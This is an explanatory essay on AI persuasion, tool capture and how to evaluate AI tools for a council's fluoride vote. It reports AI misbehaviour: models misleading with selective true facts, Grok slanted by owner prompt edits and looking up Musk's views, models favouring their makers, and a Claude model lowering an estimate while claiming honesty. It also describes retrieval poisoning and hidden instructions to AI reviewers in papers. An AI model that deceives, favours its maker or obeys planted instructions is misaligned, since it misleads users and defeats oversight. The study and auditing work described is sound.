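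There are good reasons to expect truth to win, since an honest arguer usually has more evidence and a lie can be exposed whenever somebody checks it. Some results fit this. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share who said they would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it. These were mock posts, so participants weren't risking their real reputations.

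But AI conversations in the contest with the debaters averaged 37 claims, more than people can check while they are still talking. People who want to mislead can also choose subjects where checking is hard, and they don't need to lie. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when told to be accurate, because a model can mislead with true facts, as the fluoride leaflet did.

A persuader can also choose which audience hears which claim. The chatbot could tell parents that fluoride is dangerous at any dose, and tell dentists, who would object to that, that it only wants a referendum. Finnveden suggests a law against AI systems that systematically tell different audiences contradictory things. Such a law would help only if someone could compare the conversations, but private chats leave no public record.

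### Debate before a judge

AI safety researchers have studied AI *debate*, a setting where the persuader can't choose its audience. Two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hope that a model can expose a lie more easily than its opponent can defend it.

In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, AI models debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from one model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, though, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

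In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate in conditions closer to real disputes, using claims about Covid-19 and human judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate made the judges about 10% more accurate than advice from a single model did. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream views but only about 5% for the sceptics, whose beliefs were further from the evidence.

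In a debate, both sides get equal time before the same judge. The council could copy this by having two models argue at a public meeting, but it can't make residents who have heard one side on their phones listen to the reply.

### When reach outweighs strength

Suppose a conversation with an honest chatbot moves a resident 12 points towards an accurate view of fluoride, and a conversation with a dishonest one moves her 8 points away from it. After one of each, she is 4 points closer to the accurate view than when she started. After one honest conversation and two dishonest ones, she is 4 points further from it. The effects cancel out at 1.5 dishonest conversations for every honest one.

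The break-even figure depends on how models behave. In the conspiracy experiments, it is about 1.1 (12.9 divided by 11.9) with standard GPT-4o and about 2.4 (11.0 divided by 4.6) with the instruction to use only accurate arguments. A developer who trains a model to refuse to mislead therefore weakens false persuasion without having to reach more people. This protection disappears if the campaigners use an open-weight model, since they can train the refusals out.

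The AI in the contest with the debaters kept 14% of its effect after five to ten months. At that rate, the resident's 12 points would shrink to 1.7, and one false conversation the day before the vote would leave her more than 6 points worse off. This assumes that effects add up, which they may not, but it suggests that a single information campaign months before the vote is poor protection.

Correcting specific false claims can be very effective. After the unrestricted GPT-4o had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers knew whom they had misled and with which claims, and they corrected them immediately. The council wouldn't know who had been misled or what they had been told. A false public post might get a Community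 Note, but a private chat couldn't.

### Checking what people read

A defence that sits on the reader's own screen avoids the problem of finding the people who were misled. Forethought proposes *rhetoric highlighting*, software that marks persuasive but misleading passages as a person reads. It would work in five steps:

1. Split the text into claims, including those it only implies.
2. Fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, along with other background.
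3. Run classifiers that look for particular problems, such as loaded language, selective quotation and hidden assumptions.
4. Estimate how serious each problem is.
5. Choose which flags to show, leaving out repetitive or unclear ones.

On the fluoride leaflet, the software could underline the sentence about lower IQ and point out the missing dose.

Checking an AI persuader's messages takes far more computation than writing them. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,800 words, or roughly 2,400 tokens and 90 sentences. At Forethought's estimate of five 1,000-token model calls per sentence, checking them would take 450,000 tokens, nearly 200 times as many. Forethought thinks its token count is probably too high, and at its lowest price the check would cost about 15 cents, though in a private chat that cost can't be shared with other readers.

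Forethought would therefore start with people who read important documents for a living, such as peer reviewers, policy staff and journalists. It also suggests a version that warns writers about phrases readers could misunderstand, and a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. The council clerk could use that button on every leaflet before the meeting.

A personal AI assistant could go further by reading along with the resident, finding what the fluoride chatbot left out, and giving her the other side's best case while she was still deciding. It could keep up with a fast stream of claims, which even the elite debaters couldn't match. It would also make the one-sided conversation more like a debate, though the resident would have to trust the assistant, and someone could corrupt it too.

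New models can improve such an assistant as quickly as they improve the persuaders, but people adopt tools more slowly than models improve. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes a scenario in which people drift into closed bubbles of AI-filtered information while institutions and regulators react too late. Colleagues tend to share a bubble, so a council could get a distorted picture even if it never bought a bad tool. Defences built into popular chatbots would avoid much of this delay, because people would get them without installing anything.

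Warnings take far fewer resources than assistants, but general ones work badly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that telling people a model is politically biased does make it less persuasive. In that experiment, however, ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists and had been instructed not to fabricate evidence, so the warning made people resist information that was probably sound.

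A council that tells residents to distrust chatbots could therefore reduce the influence of honest chatbots as well as dishonest ones. It would do better to warn residents about a specific trick before they encounter it, for example by telling them to ask what dose a fluoride study measured and how that compares with the level in their tap water.

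## Preventing capture and deciding which tools to trust

An assistant that checks what residents read would be a good target for anyone who wants to change their votes. *Capture* happens when someone makes a supposedly neutral tool serve their own interests. The tool's owner can do this by changing its instructions or training, and outsiders can get a similar result by changing what the tool reads or how people rate it.

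### When the owner changes the instructions

Developers steer a chatbot partly with a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before every conversation. They can change it in minutes, and users usually can't see the change. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that people may therefore attribute an answer to the model itself when it came from the company's prompt.

The best-documented case is Grok, which answers questions on X and writes Grokipedia. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that users discovered in February 2025 that its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said that the company had reversed the change and that Musk wasn't involved. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in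 South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised to publish its prompts, review every change and have a team monitor Grok around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Those measures didn't prevent a worse episode in July. xAI told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said a change elsewhere in its code had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. If xAI's account is right, a published prompt shows only part of what determines a chatbot's answers.

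A model can favour its owner without being told to. SpaceDaily reports that the news agency AFP asked Grok 4, in the week xAI released it, whether people should colonise Mars, and the model began by looking up Musk's posts on the subject. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but was made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then told it to base its answers on independent analysis.

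The New York Times tried to measure the effect of these edits by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A version for businesses, which runs without those instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the prompt probably caused most of the slant. But Musk's control had limits, since about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025). Koch and Posztos also found no clear favouritism towards his political allies on Grokipedia, so his politics may not show in everything Grok writes.

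It's harder to see what an owner has done through training. Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and the replies included a claim that second-hand smoke doesn't exist. Outsiders can't inspect a model to see how such material affected it, so they have to compare its answers over time. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a statistical method for doing this. The researchers took Grok 4's published prompt, wrote a version biased towards a conservative Christian worldview, and report that their method still worked on a prompt that long. They tried only one such edit, and the method might miss a subtler one.

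### Outsiders who change what the tool reads

Anyone can publish a page for a search-based tool to find. In a Google paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that current models are highly susceptible to false data in the collections they search and to malicious instructions in the documents they retrieve. When Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, the model gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. They could put their texts directly into the collection, though, whereas a propagandist also has to get pages ranked highly by a search engine.

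Tests involving the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, show how hard this is to measure in practice. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Some of NewsGuard's questions were leading, which may explain part of the difference.

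Alyukov and colleagues thought the references came mostly from gaps in reliable coverage rather than successful manipulation of the models. If so, a chatbot is most exposed on subjects that few good sources cover. Thousands of pages discuss whether fluoride is safe, but perhaps only three discuss the water in one town, and a campaigner could easily write three more.

Sellers also have a commercial reason to try to influence AI-written answers. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a web page could raise its visibility in those answers by up to 40%. A toothpaste company could use such edits to make its page more informative or only to make it look informative.

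In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing instructions to AI reviewers that were hidden from human readers. Some told the AI to give only a positive review. A journal can reduce the risk of this manipulation by giving the model only the text a human reader would see, and by keeping a person responsible for the verdict.

Organised raters can distort the output of tools that rely on people's ratings. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues simulated the rating model behind X's Community Notes, which shows notes that people with opposing views find helpful. They estimated that bad-faith raters could keep targeted helpful notes from appearing if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. The simulation leaves out some of X's defences, but it suggests that blocking a good note takes far fewer people than promoting a bad one.

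### Goodhart's law

These attacks all work the same way. A tool can't observe directly whether a claim is true, so it relies on signs such as how many pages repeat the claim, whether a page cites statistics, or how people rate it. Once people know a sign matters, they have a reason to produce it without the quality it used to indicate. This is Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

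Suppose a tool favors pages with statistics. At first, 80 of the 100 pages with statistics are accurate, compared with half of the pages without them. Marketers notice and add statistics to 300 other pages, of which 90 are accurate. Now only 170 of the 400 pages with statistics, or 42.5%, are accurate. The tool now favors pages that are less likely to be accurate, although the tool itself hasn't changed.

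*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that training can produce the same result without an attacker, because a model that learns to score well with human raters also learns to agree with them.

Tool builders can rely on signals that are hard to fake, such as a link to the original data, and change which signals they use from time to time. This conflicts with openness, because a published method helps people trying to game the tool as well as auditors. One compromise is to publish the method but keep the test questions secret until after each round of testing.

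### Why a mediocre tool can keep its place

Forethought uses *trust lock-in* for a state in which people keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve it. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use. Somebody with an agenda could exploit this, but Forethought thinks a more ordinary scenario is perhaps more likely, in which an early, mediocre tool wins users before better ones exist, and its maker has a commercial reason to let its output praise the tool and disparage rivals.

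Users are badly placed to notice when one tool is less accurate than another. Suppose a council's tool answers 90% of factual questions correctly and a newer rival answers 95%. A clerk who gave each tool a separate set of questions would need to check about 430 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, but she will check perhaps ten. She couldn't use this method on questions with no answer key, such as how to weigh consent.

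There is some evidence that she shouldn't ask the tool itself which product is better. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair AI systems' names with good and bad words. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly associated their own names with the good words.

The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, where the model wasn't told which model it was. It returned when they told the model it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it that it was a rival. An auditor therefore has to test the finished product with its system prompt. The models are older and the task was artificial, but the researchers also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

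The council could protect itself by keeping its records in a form other tools can read and comparing tools before each contract renewal. A clerk could put the same 50 real questions to the current tool and a rival, remove the tools' names from the answers, and have a colleague who knows the subject grade them. A test this small would reveal only large differences between the tools.

### Testing a tool for honesty and balance

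Forethought proposes a public set of tests, for journalists and others to consult, that would score AI systems on what it calls epistemic virtues. The tests would check whether a model's stated probabilities are calibrated, whether it flatters users, and whether it hedges so much that it commits to nothing. A precision test would extract every claim a careful reader could reasonably find in an answer and check each against the sources. Forethought suggests varying the tests to make it harder for developers to train for the score alone.

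The *flip test* checks a model for bias towards its creator by swapping one name in an otherwise identical question. Suppose a consumer agency uses a chatbot to grade complaints about AI companies. An auditor submits 1,000 complaints twice each, once naming the chatbot's maker and once naming a rival. The verdict is the same in 910 cases, harsher when the complaint names the rival in 60, and harsher when it names the maker in 30.

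If the name made no difference, each of the 90 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way. A split of 60 to 30, or a more uneven one, would then occur only about twice in 1,000 tries (p ≈ 0.002), so chance is an unlikely cause. The bias is fairly small, a net 30 verdicts in 1,000, or three percentage points. With 100 complaints and a split of 6 to 3, the auditor would have learned almost nothing, because chance produces a split at least that uneven about half the time.

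A flip test works only if the swap leaves the right answer unchanged, so the auditor has to leave out complaints about a product that only one company sells. The test also misses any bias that applies equally to both names. If the chatbot is lenient toward every AI company, swapping one for another won't reveal it, so the auditor would have to swap in a different kind of company, such as a bank.

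In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models. They asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst, while mentioning a possible investment in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models first. Many of the biases were small, but models mostly didn't disclose them.

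A model's account of its own reasoning offered little protection. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the user would donate to a good cause if the answer was below 40 million. In its summarised reasoning, the model started at 54 million and came down in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly saying it was being honest. A person who read only those assurances would have believed the estimate was unbiased.

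### How the laboratories measure political balance

In late 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, and Anthropic published one in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Outside checks include one by Timoneda and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which asked people from both political sides whether they approved of the models' answers.

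| Test | Size | Who grades | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 500 questions, in five political slants | GPT-5 | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models |
| Anthropic | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Even-handedness of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |
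| Timoneda | 7,500 conversations with users of randomly assigned politics | Two models, checked against human coding | On abortion, Grok accommodated conservatives only |
| *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* | 1,600 answers to 200 questions from Reddit users | 7,434 people | The default answers of every model except Grok leaned liberal |

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. The estimate also excludes answers that use web search, the kind a council researching fluoride would mostly get.

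Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt and GPT-5 without one, so the comparison wasn't quite like for like. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time on even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that avoided the request. Anthropic says its test covers mainly US politics and only single replies, and that other measures might give quite different results. It published its post as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), so companies also had a political reason to publish reassuring scores.

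Timoneda's results show that such tests can miss how a model's answers change with the user's politics. His scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking a question. GPT's answers on abortion matched the user's side, so they would look balanced on average even though each user heard only agreement. Claude refused to take a position with almost everyone, but took one 35% of the time with strongly conservative users. Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion and Grok 4.3 no longer did, yet the average position barely changed, so a single bias score would have missed the shift.

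Symmetry isn't always the right goal. *NewsBench* (2026), a set of expert-written standards for AI news answers, first sorts each question by type. A request for a speech against fluoridation should get a one-sided speech, while "Why is the council poisoning our children?" contains a premise that a good answer would correct. Timoneda found that five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking.

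### Six questions before relying on a tool

Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI system deserves trust as a source of knowledge if it has three properties. Competence includes distinguishing established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up with new information. Falsifiability means showing the evidence for a claim, how much weight each conflicting source got, and what would overturn the conclusion, so that others can prove the claim wrong. Virtuous conduct means being truthful, admitting the limits of the system's knowledge and revising answers when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues offer a framework and don't test any products, and they work for a company that sells AI systems.

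A council can turn these ideas, and the cases above, into six questions about any tool it is considering.

| Question | What to ask for | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for it, and who can change it? | Names of owners and funders, and the rules for editing its instructions | One person can change it without review |
| Is the method public? | Instructions, source rules and a dated log of changes | Only a general promise of neutrality |
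| Can a reader follow an answer to its source? | A link and a quotation for each claim | Links to sources that copy one another |
| Does it have a scored record? | All past answers that reality has since settled | A selection of successes |
| Have independent people tested it? | Results on questions the maker hadn't seen | Only the maker's own scores |
| Can people get errors corrected? | A public list of reported errors and the outcome of each | Months of unanswered requests, as on Grokipedia |

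Suppose a company offers the council a tool, funded by a dental charity, that summarises the evidence on fluoride. The clerk should check how the tool handles studies that find harm, though the funding isn't a reason to reject it. She can trace five of its claims to the original papers, then ask the vendor to show what changed in the tool over the past year.

As the giraffe estimate shows, being able to trace a claim to its source matters more than the tool's explanation of itself. Marchal and colleagues cite research showing that people given complicated explanations may ignore them, or may trust the system more just because an explanation is there. They suggest letting users open the evidence behind a claim when they want it.

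Marchal and colleagues also propose that AI systems carry verifiable credentials and keep tamper-proof logs of the queries they exchange. Investigators could then see which system introduced a false claim. These records could also help someone track what individuals ask and write, so they would need limits on who can read them.

A tool that fails one question may still be useful for some jobs. If the fluoride tool has no scored record but properly links every claim to its source, the clerk can use it to find studies and judge them herself. If it gives verdicts without sources, she shouldn't put those verdicts in a briefing, even if the tool has a good reputation.

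### Certification by opponents

People who distrust one another could share the testing. For the fluoride tool, a dental association and a group that opposes fluoridation could each write 100 questions without showing them to the vendor or each other. Each would grade all the answers, and the council would publish the two sets of grades separately. The certificate would lapse whenever the vendor changed the model or its instructions.

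*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* defines neutrality by whether approval from the two sides is balanced, which gives certifiers a way to score it. In its results, approval was significantly lower for answers to charged questions than for answers to neutral questions on the same issues, which suggests that certifiers should test both kinds. Certifiers would also need to set a minimum approval score from each side, because a useless tool that both sides disliked equally would still count as balanced.

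The scheme has the same weaknesses as Community Notes, where one camp can block a correct note and both camps can make the same mistake. Somebody also has to choose the certifiers, and a council could easily pick opponents who ask gentle questions. If the government chooses the certifiers, it gains a way to pressure the companies. A two-sided test also leaves out residents who fit neither side, such as those who only want lower water bills.

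These problems are smaller if the certifiers certify only what they can check. Both groups can verify whether a quotation appears in the study, whether the summary gives the dose, and whether a search left out a large trial. They could let the council decide whether the town should fluoridate.

### Too much trust and too little

Suppose the clerk gets equal numbers of two kinds of question. Working alone, she is right 85% of the time about what studies found, and the tool is right 98% of the time. She is right 70% of the time about how residents will react to a decision, and the tool is right 60% of the time.

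| What she does | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Always accepts the tool's answer | 79% |
| Never uses the tool | 77.5% |
| Uses it for studies but not for residents' reactions | 84% |

In this example, she does slightly worse by always distrusting the tool than by always trusting it, and clearly better than either by trusting it only where it is better than she is. A scandal like Grok's may push people towards blanket distrust by making them doubt unrelated tools too. Marchal and colleagues suggest marking each statement according to its support, so that a finding from peer-reviewed consensus looks different from something the tool assembled from blogs. If the marks are accurate, users could then decide how much to trust each sentence in an answer.

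## Measuring whether a tool improves reasoning

To know when to use a tool, people need to know how much better their decisions are with it than without it. It is easier to measure how often the tool is right or how much users like it, but a tool can do well on both measures without improving decisions.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed that people using a language model can be much less accurate than the model alone. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Given the full scenarios, three language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who discussed the scenarios with the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. That was worse than a control group that mostly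 relied on web searches and what they already knew, and the people using the models were no better at choosing what to do.

Accuracy fell at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Many people then dropped the right suggestion from their final answer. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were right, compared with 39% of the ones people kept, so people were barely able to tell which suggestions were right. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

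Tests without real users wouldn't have revealed the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the models did better than with people. The three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but only a test with real users can show whether they are.

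Users' own ratings can also mislead. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared people who worked with an AI assistant and then without it to people who never had the assistant. The assisted group did not perform reliably better in the second stage, yet they rated their own success higher.

### Choosing an outcome

Forecasts are a good way to test a reasoning tool because Brier scores are hard to dispute, but the results can take months. Factual beliefs are quicker to score. The council could ask residents at what dose the toxicology review linked fluoride to lower IQ, then check their answers against the review. The test should include both true and false claims, because a tool that makes people doubt everything would score well if every claim were false.

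If a decision has no answer key, experts can grade it without knowing who used the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used this method with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in Kenya. About half of the clinicians had an assistant built on GPT-4o that checked their notes as they typed. Two doctors independently judged each possible treatment failure, and a third settled disagreements they couldn't resolve. For the fluoride vote, experts could grade whether a briefing states the evidence correctly and includes the strongest objections, but they couldn't grade the vote itself.

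Whether the Kenyan trial looked like a success depended on which outcome was measured. Experts rated the assisted clinicians' diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly, with the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

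Most patients in these clinics recover anyway, so better advice could prevent few failures. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, and later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Smaller samples are enough to detect effects on outcomes closer to the reasoning, such as the quality of a diagnosis, but improving these may not change the outcomes people ultimately care about.

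### Choosing the comparison

Comparing a tool with no help usually overstates its benefit, because most people can already search the web. *Search or Chat?* (2026) describes a better way to test a tool that informs people. Participants learned about debated topics with either a search engine or a chatbot, and the researchers preregistered the prediction that the chatbot group would pick up fewer new arguments and reason less critically.

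A third comparison, with the AI working alone, shows whether the person adds anything, but few experiments include it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools studies that do, published between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly about older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes how the same researchers later had AI agents find, read and pool newer studies of generative AI. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

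| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A gain of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results allow that second comparison, so most of them can't show whether the person helped. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated review, and the agents may have missed studies or copied some numbers wrongly. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different studies found the same pattern.

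The results vary widely between studies. In the 2024 analysis, combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. The loss is more relevant to a council, which would mostly use a tool to choose between options.

### Why a person can make the AI worse

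A person can improve on an AI system's answers only by overruling it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The table compares three tasks, the first two from an earlier study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss and the third from a 2026 experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
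| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 70.8% | About 87% | 82.6% |

In a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at the task and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. For example, people who did little better than a coin toss at spotting fake reviews couldn't tell which of the AI's verdicts were wrong. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

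The dermatology study counted both the errors doctors kept and the errors they avoided by rejecting a tool's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors a set of questions, then showed them an answer with sources from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks, and let them change their own answers. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, and the doctor kept the wrong answer in 61 of them. In 48 cases the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31.

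Trials of diagnosis show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, notes that neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

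Beginners can gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which students with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right and those without one got 32.4%. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. This fits the 2026 analysis, in which AI helped people most on tasks it did better than they did.

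One way to avoid bad overruling is to divide the work so that the person and the AI each do what they are better at. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, studies with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons, but those studies may also have differed in other ways. In any case, a council can't hand its vote to a more accurate model, so it needs to know how much the tool improves its decisions and how much accuracy it loses by overruling the tool.

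### Keeping the groups comparable

Randomising means letting chance decide who gets the tool. Otherwise, the keenest or most able people may choose it, and their results will make it look better than it is. Researchers also need to test all the groups at the same time. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, randomly assigned 640 people to two kinds of AI help or a control task. The researchers later added a group of 321 people who searched for information on their own. This group was similar in age, education and politics, but the news may have changed by then, so the researchers treat comparisons with it as weaker evidence.

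Dropping participants after an experiment has begun can undo the randomisation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people a GPT-5 assistant for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, but a person who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers. The control group lost 43 of 163 people and the AI group lost only 6 of 191, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

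In a second experiment, the researchers used an easy test to exclude people before anyone had the assistant, and the two groups lost similar shares of participants. The AI group still did worse once the assistant was gone, but the gap shrank from 17 percentage points (57% against 74%) to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in how often people gave up on a problem was no longer statistically significant.

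A before-and-after design, like the one Chanda and colleagues used, avoids unequal groups by comparing each doctor's answers before and after using the AI. But part of the gain may come from answering a second time, as it seemed to in Dalkey's Delphi experiments. A control group that answers twice without the AI would show how large that part is.

### Testing again without the tool

People may do better while using a tool but learn nothing, or even get worse at the task. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly a thousand high school maths students. Those who practised with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and the harm largely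 disappeared. But they did no better on the test than students who had practised on their own (KQED, *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*).

How people use the assistant probably matters. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference might reflect the kind of person who asks for answers. The groups had scored about equally on the easy first test, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

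The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't measure the effects of years of use. Testing people without the tool matters more for some jobs than others. A clerk who will always have the software may not need to remember how to search a medical database, but she does need to notice when the software's summary looks wrong. A council could test that by giving staff a few briefings with planted errors every six months and comparing how well daily users of the tool and other staff catch them.

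### Harm that an average hides

CORA made 37 of the 46 doctors more accurate and only one less accurate, but doctors were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the groups are based on the doctors' own ratings, but the results suggest that a test of the fluoride tool should include wrong answers with plausible links.

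Experience gives people some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product might be wrong less often, but its users might then be even less prepared for errors.

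Researchers should choose which subgroups to examine before they see the results. If they check 20 subgroups for a tool that has no effect, they should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% threshold. For the council, sensible subgroups would be people who know little about the subject and people who already have a strong view.

### Testing groups

If half of a council's members get the fluoride tool, they will tell the others what they learned from it at the next meeting, so the two halves will end up with similar beliefs even if the tool changed everyone's mind. Researchers therefore have to randomise whole groups, giving the tool to everyone in some councils and no one in others. The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, so each clinician had the assistant for all patients or for none. A software error still briefly gave the assistant to some clinicians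 in the control group.

Randomising whole groups makes a trial larger. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small but could be worth having. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 390 people in each arm if they randomise individuals. Members of the same group tend to resemble one another, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. Researchers multiply the sample by the *design effect*:

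design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

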